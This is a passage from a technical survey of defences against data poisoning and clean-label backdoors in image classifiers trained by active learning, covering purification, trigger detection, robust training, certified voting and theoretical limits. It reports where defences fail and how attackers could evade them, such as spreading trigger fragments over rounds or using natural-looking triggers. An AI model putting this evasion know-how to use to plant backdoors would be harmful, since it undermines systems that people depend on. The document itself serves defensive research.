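Purification relies on the trigger being more fragile than the rest of the picture. *DataElixir* (Zhou, Lv and colleagues, 2023) adds noise to each training image, then restores the image with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. The generator has learned what ordinary pictures look like, so it should restore the sign but not the trigger. Each image goes through several rounds of this process.

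DataElixir selects images to replace based on the predictions of a model trained on the suspect data. The prediction for a stop sign mislabelled "speed limit" should change from "speed limit" to "stop" as the sticker disappears. The prediction for a real speed-limit sign with a sticker may remain "speed limit" throughout, and DataElixir would then keep the original image with its trigger. It might do better on images that are hard to classify. Turner and colleagues found that their model could not recognise the poisoned images once the trigger was gone, so their predictions might change.

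Xiang and colleagues tested DataElixir against their invisible clean-label trigger:

| Dataset | Attack success before purification | After purification |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small sample | 98% | 78% |
| Ten ImageNet classes, small sample | 72% | 51% |
| Celebrity faces, small sample | 98% | 82% |

Purification helped, but the attack still worked more than half of the time on every dataset. The trigger also came from a diffusion model, so the purifier may have treated it as a natural part of the picture. Purification could be more effective against noise added directly to the pixels, so these figures may not apply to other clean-label triggers.

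Yang and colleagues tested the faint *Checkerboard* pattern against seven other defences, and against twelve more in an appendix. None of them consistently removed the backdoor without making the model substantially less useful.

### Running the defences in every round

None of these studies used an active learning loop, but the way each method works determines where it could fit:

| Defence | Can it act before retraining? | Work per round |
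|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | No | About 15 seconds per class in the 2019 face-recognition test |
| People inspecting altered images | No | One model to judge |
| STRIP | No | About 6 seconds per 1,000 images, with 10 blends each |
| Cognitive distillation | No | 100 optimisation steps per image |
| Regenerating every image | Yes | Many denoising steps, once per image |

The first four depend on a model that has already learned the trigger. The current model has not learned it when the first poisoned batch arrives, so they have nothing to detect. As with the feature-based detectors, the operator would have to retrain first, hold back the new model until the test was complete, and return to the old one if the test raised an alarm.

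The computing time is manageable for small systems. Neural Cleanse took 5.2 hours on a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, and a faster version took 1.3 hours. At the slower version's rate per class, a model with 43 classes would take about ten minutes. Wang and colleagues estimated that the full search would take up to 17 days for some larger models, which is impractical in every round. Cognitive distillation is best limited to new images, because running its 100 steps on every image would take more passes through the data than the 60 that Huang and colleagues used to train their CIFAR-10 networks.

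Running Neural Cleanse repeatedly could also provide a better comparison, between each class and its own earlier results. If the smallest pattern for "speed limit" shrank from 60 pixels to 20 after one batch, the operator would have reason to inspect that batch, even if the class was not an outlier. Ordinary retraining also changes these sizes, so the operator would first need to know how much they vary between clean rounds.

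STRIP flags images whose predictions hardly change when they are blended with other images. This gives it an advantage over outlier filters in active learning, because it would not flag a foggy sign that confuses the model, and the operator would keep more of the uncertain images they had paid to label. But STRIP is of little use on a batch before retraining, because the acquisition function has chosen images the model is unsure about, which STRIP is unlikely to flag.

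Regeneration is the only one of these defences that could stop poison before it affects the model. DataElixir as published needs a trained classifier, but an operator could instead regenerate every image and keep the annotators' labels. Regenerating the images before selection might also remove the slight changes that make poisoned images look uncertain. The generator might fill in a blurred number on a speed-limit sign incorrectly, so annotators should see the original photograph, and the operator should check that the regenerated image still matches its label.

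If a test finds nothing after an early round, the operator should repeat it later, because the backdoor may have been too weak to detect and each new batch can add more poison. Mendez's attacks usually grew stronger over several rounds.

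## Robust-training experiments: learning from poisoned data without learning the trigger

Robust training changes how a model learns, so it can train on data containing undetected poison without picking up the trigger. Abbasi and colleagues recommend it against clean-label attacks, where auditing the labels does not help. Researchers have tried three main approaches: training on images altered to confuse the model, watching for images the model learns unusually fast, and limiting how much the model can learn from any one image.

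### Adversarial training

Adversarial training looks for the model parameters θ that solve

min_θ Σᵢ max ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ′), yᵢ), where ‖xᵢ′ − xᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every image i.

For each training image xᵢ with label yᵢ, the inner step searches for the altered version xᵢ′ that gives the model the largest error, ℓ. The alteration cannot be larger than the radius, ε. The outer step then adjusts the model to classify the altered versions correctly.

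The logistic model described earlier shows how this weakens a trigger. In ordinary training, a speed-limit sign with a sticker raises the sticker's weight, v, by 1 − p. Once v is above zero, adversarial training fades the sticker on speed-limit signs, because the sticker helps the model classify them correctly. It also adds a faint sticker to stop signs, because this makes the model more likely to misclassify them.

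Suppose the sticker has a strength of 1, the radius is 0.5, and the predicted probabilities stay fixed. A stickered speed-limit sign with p = 0.40 pushes v up by 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.30, half as much as before. A clean speed-limit sign with p = 0.90 pushes v down by 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05, so six clean signs cancel one poisoned sign. A radius of 1 or more would stop the poisoned sign from pushing v up at all, but the model can still learn something from a sticker stronger than the radius.

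Besides sending triggered images to paid annotators, *Double-Cross Attacks* tested adversarial training in a simulated active-learning loop. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training in every round with a perturbation radius of 0.5 cut the attack success rate from over 60 per cent to 15.5 per cent, or 23.2 per cent with a stronger trigger. Accuracy on clean images was 90 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for an ordinary model, and a radius of 1 would have reduced it to 81 per cent.

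The triggers in this test were somewhat visible, though the subject of each image was still clear. Adversarial training may therefore make a tampering check more useful by forcing attackers to use triggers that people can see.

### Matching the changes to the trigger

Adversarial training that limits how much each pixel can change gives little protection against a small, bold patch. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) put a 3-by-3-pixel checkerboard on 250 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images. When adversarial training could change each pixel by up to 12 of its 255 brightness levels, the attack still succeeded 100 per cent of the time, and clean accuracy fell to about 80 per cent. A limit of 16 levels stopped the attack but reduced clean accuracy to about 70 per cent.

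The attack became more successful as the radius increased, up to 12 levels. This is probably because the changes obscured the ordinary features of the image but could not hide a black-and-white patch, so the model relied more on the patch. Turner and colleagues had used the same effect to strengthen their attack.

Moving pixels worked better than recolouring them against the patch attack. When the model was trained on images slightly distorted to confuse it, the attack almost never succeeded and accuracy was about 85 per cent. Distortion did not work well against a faint picture blended into the whole image, but limited changes to pixel colours did stop that attack. An operator does not know which kind of trigger to expect, so Gao and colleagues combined the two methods.

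### Learning speed as a clue

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, start from the observation that models often learn poisoned images faster than clean ones. Their method has three steps:

1. Hold the loss up. Early in training, the model minimises sign(ℓ − γ)·ℓ for each image, where the threshold γ is usually 0.5. If an image's loss falls below γ, training pushes it back up. Poisoned images tend to fall below the threshold anyway.
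2. Isolate. The operator sets aside the 1 per cent of images with the lowest loss.
3. Unlearn. Training continues on the other images and deliberately increases the loss on the isolated ones. This weakens the link between the trigger and the target class, even if most of the poison is still in the training data.

Li and colleagues measured learning speed for nine attacks on CIFAR-10, with 10 per cent of the training data poisoned. The average loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones for all nine. For six attacks, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data. The stripe signal, a clean-label attack, was one of the three slower ones. Stronger attacks and more poison made the loss fall faster.

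Other researchers have since refined the method. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) lists versions that adjust the split between clean and poisoned data during training, isolate poison gradually to reduce false alarms, or use causal modelling to separate the trigger from the true class.

### Training a model to find the poison

Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, train a strongly backdoored model to find poisoned images. Their method, HARVEY, needs no verified set. It ranks images by the loss C(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives the image's label and C is a constant. This loss is proportional to the push in the logistic model.

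HARVEY first trains an ordinary model and treats the half of the data with the lowest loss as suspicious. It then trains a new model on the suspicious images and makes it unlearn the others. Over 20 rounds, this model becomes better at recognising the trigger and worse at everything else. HARVEY flags an image if the model gives its label a probability above one half, then uses an earlier version of the model to restore clean images that it flagged by mistake. It trains the final classifier on the images that remain unflagged.

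These are the results for Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack:

| Data | Target class poisoned | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with HARVEY | Attack success without defence | Attack success with HARVEY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 94.3% | 93.5% | 100% | 0.5% |
| German traffic signs | 50% | 97.2% | 96.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 100% | 57.4% | 57.4% | 100% | 0% |

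The Tiny ImageNet result is less impressive than it looks. The target class had 500 images, all poisoned, and HARVEY removed 99 per cent of them. That left the final classifier about five images to learn the class from, so it was unlikely to assign any image to it. With 200 classes, losing one completely lowers average accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

On CIFAR-10, HARVEY removed 99.9 per cent of the 2,500 poisoned images, but it also removed about 1,600 clean ones. Many of these clean images probably came from the target class, because Zhao and Wressnegger found that its clean images were the hardest to separate from the poisoned ones. That class had only 2,500 clean images. Average accuracy fell by 0.7 points, which could mean a fall of seven points in one of the ten classes and no change in the others.

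A rival method, DBD, treats poisoned examples as mislabelled. The same clean-label attack still succeeded against it 100 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, though DBD did stop the attack on traffic signs.

### Poison that the model finds hard

Active learning selects images that the current model is unsure about, so the selected poison often starts with a high loss. If the model assigns a probability of 0.40 to the label of a stickered speed-limit sign, the loss is 0.92, compared with 0.01 for a clean sign whose label gets 0.99. If the operator continues training the current model, the images with the lowest loss will probably be old, easy ones. Anti-backdoor learning would then isolate and unlearn clean images while the poison stayed in the training data.

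The operator can avoid this by training a new network from scratch in each round. The network would then learn a foggy sign's shape slowly, but it might learn the sticker quickly because the sticker looks the same on every poisoned sign. HARVEY's results on Turner and colleagues' attack show that hard images can still be detected when enough of them share a trigger.

The amount of poison matters, however. In HARVEY's CIFAR-10 test, 2,500 images carried the trigger, compared with about 45 in the first batch calculated earlier for Zhi and colleagues' attack. If every image pushed the trigger's weight equally, the larger set would push it 56 times as much in each pass through the data. With only 45 images, the network might learn the trigger no faster than ordinary features. Zhao and Wressnegger also tested smaller amounts of poison, but only with dirty-label attacks.

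Isolating a fixed share of the data can also make the model unlearn clean images. With 50,000 training images, 1 per cent is 500, so even if anti-backdoor learning isolated all 45 poisoned images, it would also unlearn 455 clean ones.

Newer triggers can be harder to separate from an image's ordinary features. Zhao and Wressnegger, in *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, argue that training a clean model does not always require strictly separating clean images from poisoned ones.

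### Private training and random changes

Researchers developed differential privacy to protect the people whose data a model uses. It ensures that adding or removing one sample barely changes the result of training. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) explains that this also prevents a single poisoned sample from having a disproportionate effect. The paper describes the usual method, DP-SGD, which limits the size of each sample's gradient and adds random noise.

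The protection weakens when many samples carry the same trigger. In the simplest form of differential privacy, with a privacy parameter of 0.1, one sample can multiply the probability of any training result by at most e^0.1, or about 1.11. Fifty samples together can multiply it by up to e^5, or about 148. The gradients also add up. If the method lets each sample shift the sticker's weight by at most 0.1, then 45 stickered signs can together shift it by up to 4.5, while the amount of noise stays the same.

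Limiting gradients also reduces what the model learns from clean but difficult images, which are the ones an active learner has paid to label.

The evidence that differentially private training stops backdoors is weak. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) reports that in an early test, DP-SGD gave some protection against certain poisoning attacks, but its results against backdoors were not promising. The paper also cites researchers who argue that any protection may come from training settings other than the noise DP-SGD adds.

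Random changes to the training images, known as data augmentation, also make it harder for a model to learn from the exact details of one image. Li and colleagues turned off augmentation in their attack tests because it hinders backdoors. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* cites work in which strong augmentation defended against backdoors and improved privacy guarantees without reducing the model's accuracy.

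Gao and colleagues found that random changes cost more accuracy than adversarial ones for the same protection:

| Trigger | Changes during training | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | None | 94.8% | 100% |
| Patch | Random distortion | 83.7% | 45.0% |
| Patch | Stronger random distortion | 80.5% | 9.9% |
| Patch | Adversarial distortion | 84.2% | 3.0% |
| Blended picture | None | 94.5% | 98.5% |
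| Blended picture | Random noise | 86.9% | 56.9% |
| Blended picture | Adversarial noise | 87.2% | 4.6% |

Random changes rarely happen to disrupt the trigger, while the adversarial search looks for whatever the model relies on.

They also compared all three approaches on Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack. On CIFAR-10, 10 per cent of the target class was poison.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 attack success |
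|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% | 88.6% | 75.9% | 98.7% |
| DP-SGD | 71.2% | 99.4% | 23.8% | 95.9% |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 83.4% | 0% | 67.8% | 86.0% |
| Combined adversarial training | 82.2% | 0.2% | 56.7% | 0.04% |

DP-SGD greatly reduced accuracy and did not stop the attack. Anti-backdoor learning worked on only one of the two datasets. Combined adversarial training, the researchers' own method, stopped the attack on both, but it reduced accuracy by 12 points on CIFAR-10 and 19 on CIFAR-100. These losses could exceed the accuracy gained by using active learning to choose which examples to label.

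### A loop with a dishonest annotator

*Active Learning Under Malicious Mislabeling and Poisoning Attacks* (Lin, Luley and Xiong, 2021) added adversarial examples to an active learning loop. The system selected images unlike those it had already labelled, then made altered copies that reused the annotators' labels. After each round, it checked the model's accuracy on a secret set of images. If accuracy fell, three more people relabelled the new images, and the system discarded any they disagreed on.

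The researchers used only two CIFAR-10 classes, aeroplanes and frogs, with 3,000 training images. Without an attack, their system needed an average of 572 labels to reach 89 per cent accuracy, compared with 1,186 for random selection. They then simulated eleven annotators, one of whom always labelled aeroplanes as frogs. Random selection without the extra checks never did much better than guessing, while the full system reached 89 per cent with about a third of the images.

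A clean-label backdoor would not set off these checks, because accuracy on ordinary images would not fall.

Lin and colleagues also tested targeted poison with no trigger. Their system reached overall accuracy similar to that of random selection with half as many labels. But the researchers note that this attack leaves overall accuracy unchanged, so the result does not show that the model classified the attacker's chosen images correctly.

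### Retraining in every round

A weak backdoor can grow stronger as the active-learning loop continues. In the Double-Cross test of adversarial training, the attack succeeded 23.2 per cent of the time after 20 rounds, and the researchers expected further training to raise that rate by 1 to 10 percentage points. Robust training may therefore slow an attack that still succeeds eventually.

An attacker can also spread a trigger over several rounds. In dirty-label tests, Mendez put a different fragment of the trigger on the poisoned images in each round, then tested the model with all the fragments together. On traffic signs, the attack succeeded about 70 to 90 per cent of the time by round 15, whereas one network learned the trigger almost perfectly within three rounds when the poisoned images carried all of it. Adversarial training might struggle with this attack, because each fragment could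 be within the radius even if the complete trigger was well outside it.

Adversarial training is likely to work better on the whole labelled set than on the new batch alone. In the logistic example, the 45 stickered signs push the sticker's weight up by 45 × 0.30, or 13.5, under adversarial training. The five or six clean speed-limit signs in the same batch push it down by only about 0.3. If the operator also includes 5,000 older speed-limit signs with p = 0.99, they push it down by another 25, which more than cancels the effect of the poison.

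Retraining on everything takes longer, and adversarial training adds a search for the worst change to each image. HARVEY took 0.95 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.52 hours for ordinary training. It reduced accuracy on clean datasets by 0.1 to 1.3 points, so running it every round may be practical. But it starts by treating half the data as suspicious, and Zhao and Wressnegger did not test it on the few hundred labels an active learner might have in its first rounds.

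Adversarial training might also make poisoned images less likely to be selected. Zhi and colleagues raised uncertainty scores by changing the images slightly, and an adversarially trained model should respond less to such changes. An operator could test this by counting how many of the altered images a standard model and an adversarially trained model each select.

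## Theory: what can be guaranteed, and what no detector can know

Each detector described so far assumes something about triggers, such as that they are small or that a network learns them quickly. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that every detector must make some such assumption. Other researchers have proved that some predictions withstand a limited amount of poison, but most of these proofs assume a training set that does not depend on the model.

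### When a trigger is just another feature

The argument's first premise is that methods that provably remove bad data need a precise description of good data, such as that measurements follow a bell curve, and nobody has such a description of photographs. The second is that a trigger can be something that already occurs in the data. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and left the label "cat" unchanged. The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else.

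Cats in hats are rare but plausible, so an honest collection could contain much the same pictures as a poisoned one. A detector that uses only the data must give the same result whether the pictures came from an attacker or an honest supplier. It will either miss the attack or raise a false alarm.

Some triggers work without any poisoned training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model classify it as "tennis ball", and adding antlers pushes CIFAR-10 models towards "deer". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) also describes small patches that work as triggers in models trained on clean data.

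A label check cannot help here, because the labels are right. A tampering check can also fail, because the pixels may hold no trace of the image's history. If an attacker puts yellow stickers on real speed-limit signs and photographs them, an inspector would be correct to call the photographs unaltered, but they would still poison the training set. The useful evidence is outside the image, such as who supplied it and whether other people's photographs of the same sign show the sticker.

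Some triggers can still be detected under this argument. Optimised noise does not occur in ordinary photographs, so a detector can look for it. Natural-looking poison may be weak, as it was in Dao and colleagues' facial recognition tests.

### A proof about universal detectors

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove a related limit. In their setting, a coin toss decides whether a training set is clean or partly poisoned, and the detector has to say which. Guessing is wrong half of the time. Suppose the defender wants an error rate of at most α against every possible attack. Even a detector that knows the exact distribution of clean data then needs a training set of size

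N ≥ ½ ln 2α + √(¼(ln 2α)² + (β|X| − 1) ln(1/2α)),

where |X| is the number of possible samples and β is the largest overlap allowed between the clean and poisoned distributions, from 0 (none) to 1 (identical).

For a table with a million possible records, an overlap of 0.1 and an error rate of 5 per cent, the minimum is about 480 samples. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 256³⁰⁷² possible values, so the minimum has about 3,700 digits. Collecting more images known to be clean does not lower this minimum.

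If clean and poisoned samples never coincide, β is zero and the limit disappears. A noise pattern that no camera would produce may come close to this, but a sticker on a real sign does not. The theorem also concerns the worst case and does not require the poisoned data to plant a working backdoor. It rules out a detector that works against all attacks, but not one designed for particular kinds.

### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

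Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own. For any feature, let g(k) be the model's average score for the correct label on images with that feature, when k of the training images had it. The feature's strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the gain from one more such image. They assume that the trigger is stronger than any other feature found in the same number of images. Their reason is that a successful attack must raise the score steeply at some point between no poison and all of it. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger.

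The proof also assumes that the result of training is roughly the sum of the individual images' contributions. Under both assumptions, the poisoned images are provably the only solution to a certain optimisation problem. Solving it exactly takes too long, so the paper's detector approximates the solution and usually removes the most suspicious 10 per cent of the data.

In four clean-label tests on CIFAR-10, the defence raised accuracy on images with the trigger from between 42 and 76 per cent to about 84 to 85 per cent, and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 2 to 3 points. In one dirty-label test, the assumption failed at first because half of the data already contained enough poison for the model to learn the trigger fully. More poison made no difference, so the measured strength was zero. Training on smaller random subsets solved the problem.

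Each test of the method took 100,000 trained models, which would be impractical to repeat in every round of active learning. Its assumption could also lead it to flag the wrong images. Khaddaj and colleagues' example of a strong natural feature is a rare dog breed, where each extra picture quickly improves accuracy. Active learning is meant to select pictures like these, and the detector might remove them if the backdoor were still weak.

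### Guarantees by majority vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limit the damage that poison can do without trying to find it:

1. Split. A fixed formula assigns each training sample to one of k parts, using nothing but the sample itself.
2. Train. Each part trains its own model.
3. Vote. The models vote on each new image, and the class with the most votes wins.

Suppose 50 models vote on a stop sign with a sticker, and 37 vote for stop, 12 for speed limit and 1 for yield, so stop leads by 25. An added poisoned sample enters only one part of the training data, so it can change only one vote. Moving that vote from stop to speed limit reduces the lead by two. Even if 12 poisoned samples each did this, stop would still win by 25 to 24, but a thirteenth could reverse the result.

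In general, the number of changes the vote withstands is half the lead, rounded down. If the runner-up would win a tie, the operator subtracts one from the lead before halving it, which still gives 12 here. Altering an existing sample counts as two changes, because it removes one sample and adds another that may belong to a different part. The same lead therefore withstands only six altered samples.

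The guarantee holds for any trigger and any labels, but it only ensures that the answer is the same as it would have been without the poison. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that protection against backdoors therefore assumes the trigger would not fool a model trained on clean data. A tennis ball used as a trigger might fool such a model.

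The method also costs a lot of accuracy on harder datasets:

| Data | Models | Accuracy | Added or removed samples withstood, for half of the test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

Ordinary training on CIFAR-10 can reach about 95 per cent accuracy. When the training set is split into 50 parts, each model sees about 1,000 images and alone is right only 56 per cent of the time. Accuracy falls most on rare images, because splitting 100 images of foggy signs among 50 models leaves two for each.

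Another version of Levine and Feizi's method reaches 90.9 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its predictions for half of the test images withstand 25 wrong training labels. It learns features from all the images without their labels, so it assumes the images are clean, but in active learning an outsider can poison them.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each sample in several models. There may be little room for further progress. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, both voting methods are already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided they use the model that learns from the fewest examples.

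### A certified detector for uneven classes

*RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) offers guarantees for detection itself, including when some classes are much larger than others. Uneven classes are common in active learning and can make older detectors fail. In one test on handwritten digits, activation clustering found 62 per cent of the poison when the largest class was twice the size of the smallest, but only 0.1 per cent when it was 200 times the size.

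RPP trains a model on the suspect data, adds random noise to each image several times, and averages the largest change in any class probability:

score = (1/J) Σⱼ maxₖ |pₖ(x) − pₖ(x + εⱼ)|,

where J is the number of noisy copies, usually three. A strong trigger keeps the prediction steady, so a low score is suspicious. If the largest changes for a stickered sign are 0.01, 0.03 and 0.02, its score is 0.02. The threshold comes from clean calibration images. With 100 of them and a target false alarm rate of 5 per cent, it is the sixth-lowest score.

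The first guarantee is that the expected false alarm rate is at most α + 1/(n + 1), or about 6 per cent here, if clean suspect images come from the same distribution as the n calibration images. In the main tests on CIFAR-10, the actual rate was between 6 and 30 per cent. A mismatch between the two sets of images probably explains part of the excess. When the calibration images were as unevenly spread across classes as the training data, the rate was 3 to 7 per cent at class imbalance ratios of up to 10 to 1.

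The second guarantee is meant to ensure that RPP catches every trigger of at least a certain size,

R = σ(Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

Here σ is the noise level, p is the target class's probability on the triggered image, ζ is an upper limit on the score, and q is an upper limit on how often the image without the trigger is assigned the target class under noise. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations. The theorem assumes that noise always lowers the target class's probability on a triggered image.

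However, the proof shows only that a low score requires a large trigger. It follows that smaller triggers will escape, but not that RPP will catch larger ones, so the evidence for its detection rate comes from experiments.

The tests of certification used only dirty-label attacks. In separate tests on CIFAR-10, RPP also detected three clean-label attacks, each of which succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time without a defence:

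| Attack | Poison caught, 2 to 1 | False alarms, 2 to 1 | Poison caught, 100 to 1 | False alarms, 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe signal | 93% | 5% | 74% | 13% |
| Sleeper Agent, a hidden-trigger attack | 94% | 25% | 59% | 4% |
| *Narcissus* | 96% | 17% | 67% | 19% |

The ratios compare the largest class with the smallest. These results are good for such varied attacks, but RPP, like the other detectors that depend on a trained model, may miss weak backdoors in early rounds. The limit on false alarms would not apply to a batch chosen for uncertainty unless the operator chose the calibration images the same way.

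### Learning from correct labels without being misled

Learning theory has a more hopeful result for clean-label attacks if the model may answer "don't know". In the setting that Goel, Hanneke, Moran and Shetty studied in 2023, samples arrive one at a time, and an attacker can insert any number of them, all correctly labelled. The learner is penalised for wrong answers and for abstaining on honest samples, but not for abstaining on the attacker's samples.

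Suppose signs above some unknown level of redness are stop signs. The learner has seen a speed-limit sign at 40 and a stop sign at 60, so the cut-off must be between them. It answers outside this gap and abstains inside it. A correctly labelled sample at 50 only narrows the gap, whoever supplied it. After m honest samples, the next one has at most a 2/(m + 1) chance of falling in the gap, so on average the learner would abstain on fewer than 15 of the first 1,000.

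This example is realisable, meaning that one of the rules under consideration gives the right label every time. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) corrects errors in the 2023 proofs and extends the analysis to labels that are sometimes wrong at random. With such labels, the learner can no longer discard a rule because a single label contradicts it. The extension covers only cut-off rules like the one for redness.

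The same reasoning applies to a backdoor. Stickered speed-limit signs fit both the rule "go by the shape" and the rule "go by the sticker". The rules disagree about a stickered stop sign, so the learner would abstain and the attack would fail. But a deep network can represent a vast number of rules that fit the training data and disagree about almost every new image, so a learner that abstained whenever they disagreed would hardly ever answer.

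### When one poisoned image changes the selection

Levine and Feizi's guarantee requires that adding one sample leaves the rest of the data unchanged. Active learning breaks this condition. With a fixed labelling budget, a selected poisoned image displaces a clean one, which makes two changes, an addition and a removal. The retrained model then scores the pool differently. If 30 of the next 100 selected images differ, the training set has 60 more changes, but with a lead of 25 votes the guarantee covers only 12. This is an inference from the papers' conditions, as none of them proves that voting guarantees fail in active learning.

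Wrong labels can cause a similar problem. *Corruption Robust Active Learning* (2021) explains that a learner which chooses its own data can become confident in a wrong hypothesis, use it to choose more data and never recover, even after the attack stops.

*Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) proves guarantees that extend to active learning. The learner gives each answer together with a share of corrupted training data, η, up to which the answer is certain to be correct. Suppose 100 labelled signs have redness levels from 1 to 100, and a cut-off at 50 fits them all. If an attacker may have corrupted five, the true cut-off could be anywhere from about 45 to 55, and the learner guarantees its answers only outside that range. In active learning, the guarantees hold even if the attacker adapts to the learner's choices and concentrates all the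 corruption on the samples the learner asks people to label.

Their guarantee requires the true rule to belong to a known set, and it covers only inputs on which all the rules with few errors agree. It would probably not cover a stop sign with a sticker on it. Selection can also use up the guarantee's allowance for poisoned examples, because poison that is rare in the pool can fill almost half of a batch, as in the calculation for Zhi and colleagues' attack.

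Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, consider an attacker who watches the model after every update before choosing the next poisoned sample. They calculate an upper limit on the long-run average damage for linear classifiers and for estimating an average, and leave deep learning to future work. None of the attacks in their image tests exceeded the limit. But they assume that clean samples always come from the same distribution and that poison arrives at a fixed rate, and in active learning the model influences both.

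An operator could restore the voting guarantee by using a fixed formula to choose which images to label, based on each image alone. This would be much like random selection and would lose the benefit of choosing uncertain images.

One could also split the pool first and run a separate active learning loop on each part, with no shared model. Each poisoned image could then affect only one loop and one vote, as long as annotators label each image independently. The guarantee would have to cover every poisoned image in the pool, including those that no loop selected. Fifty loops could withstand at most 25 poisoned images, while Zhi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 pool contained 50 at the lower poisoning rate. A budget of 1,000 labels would also leave each model with only 20, or two per class with ten classes.
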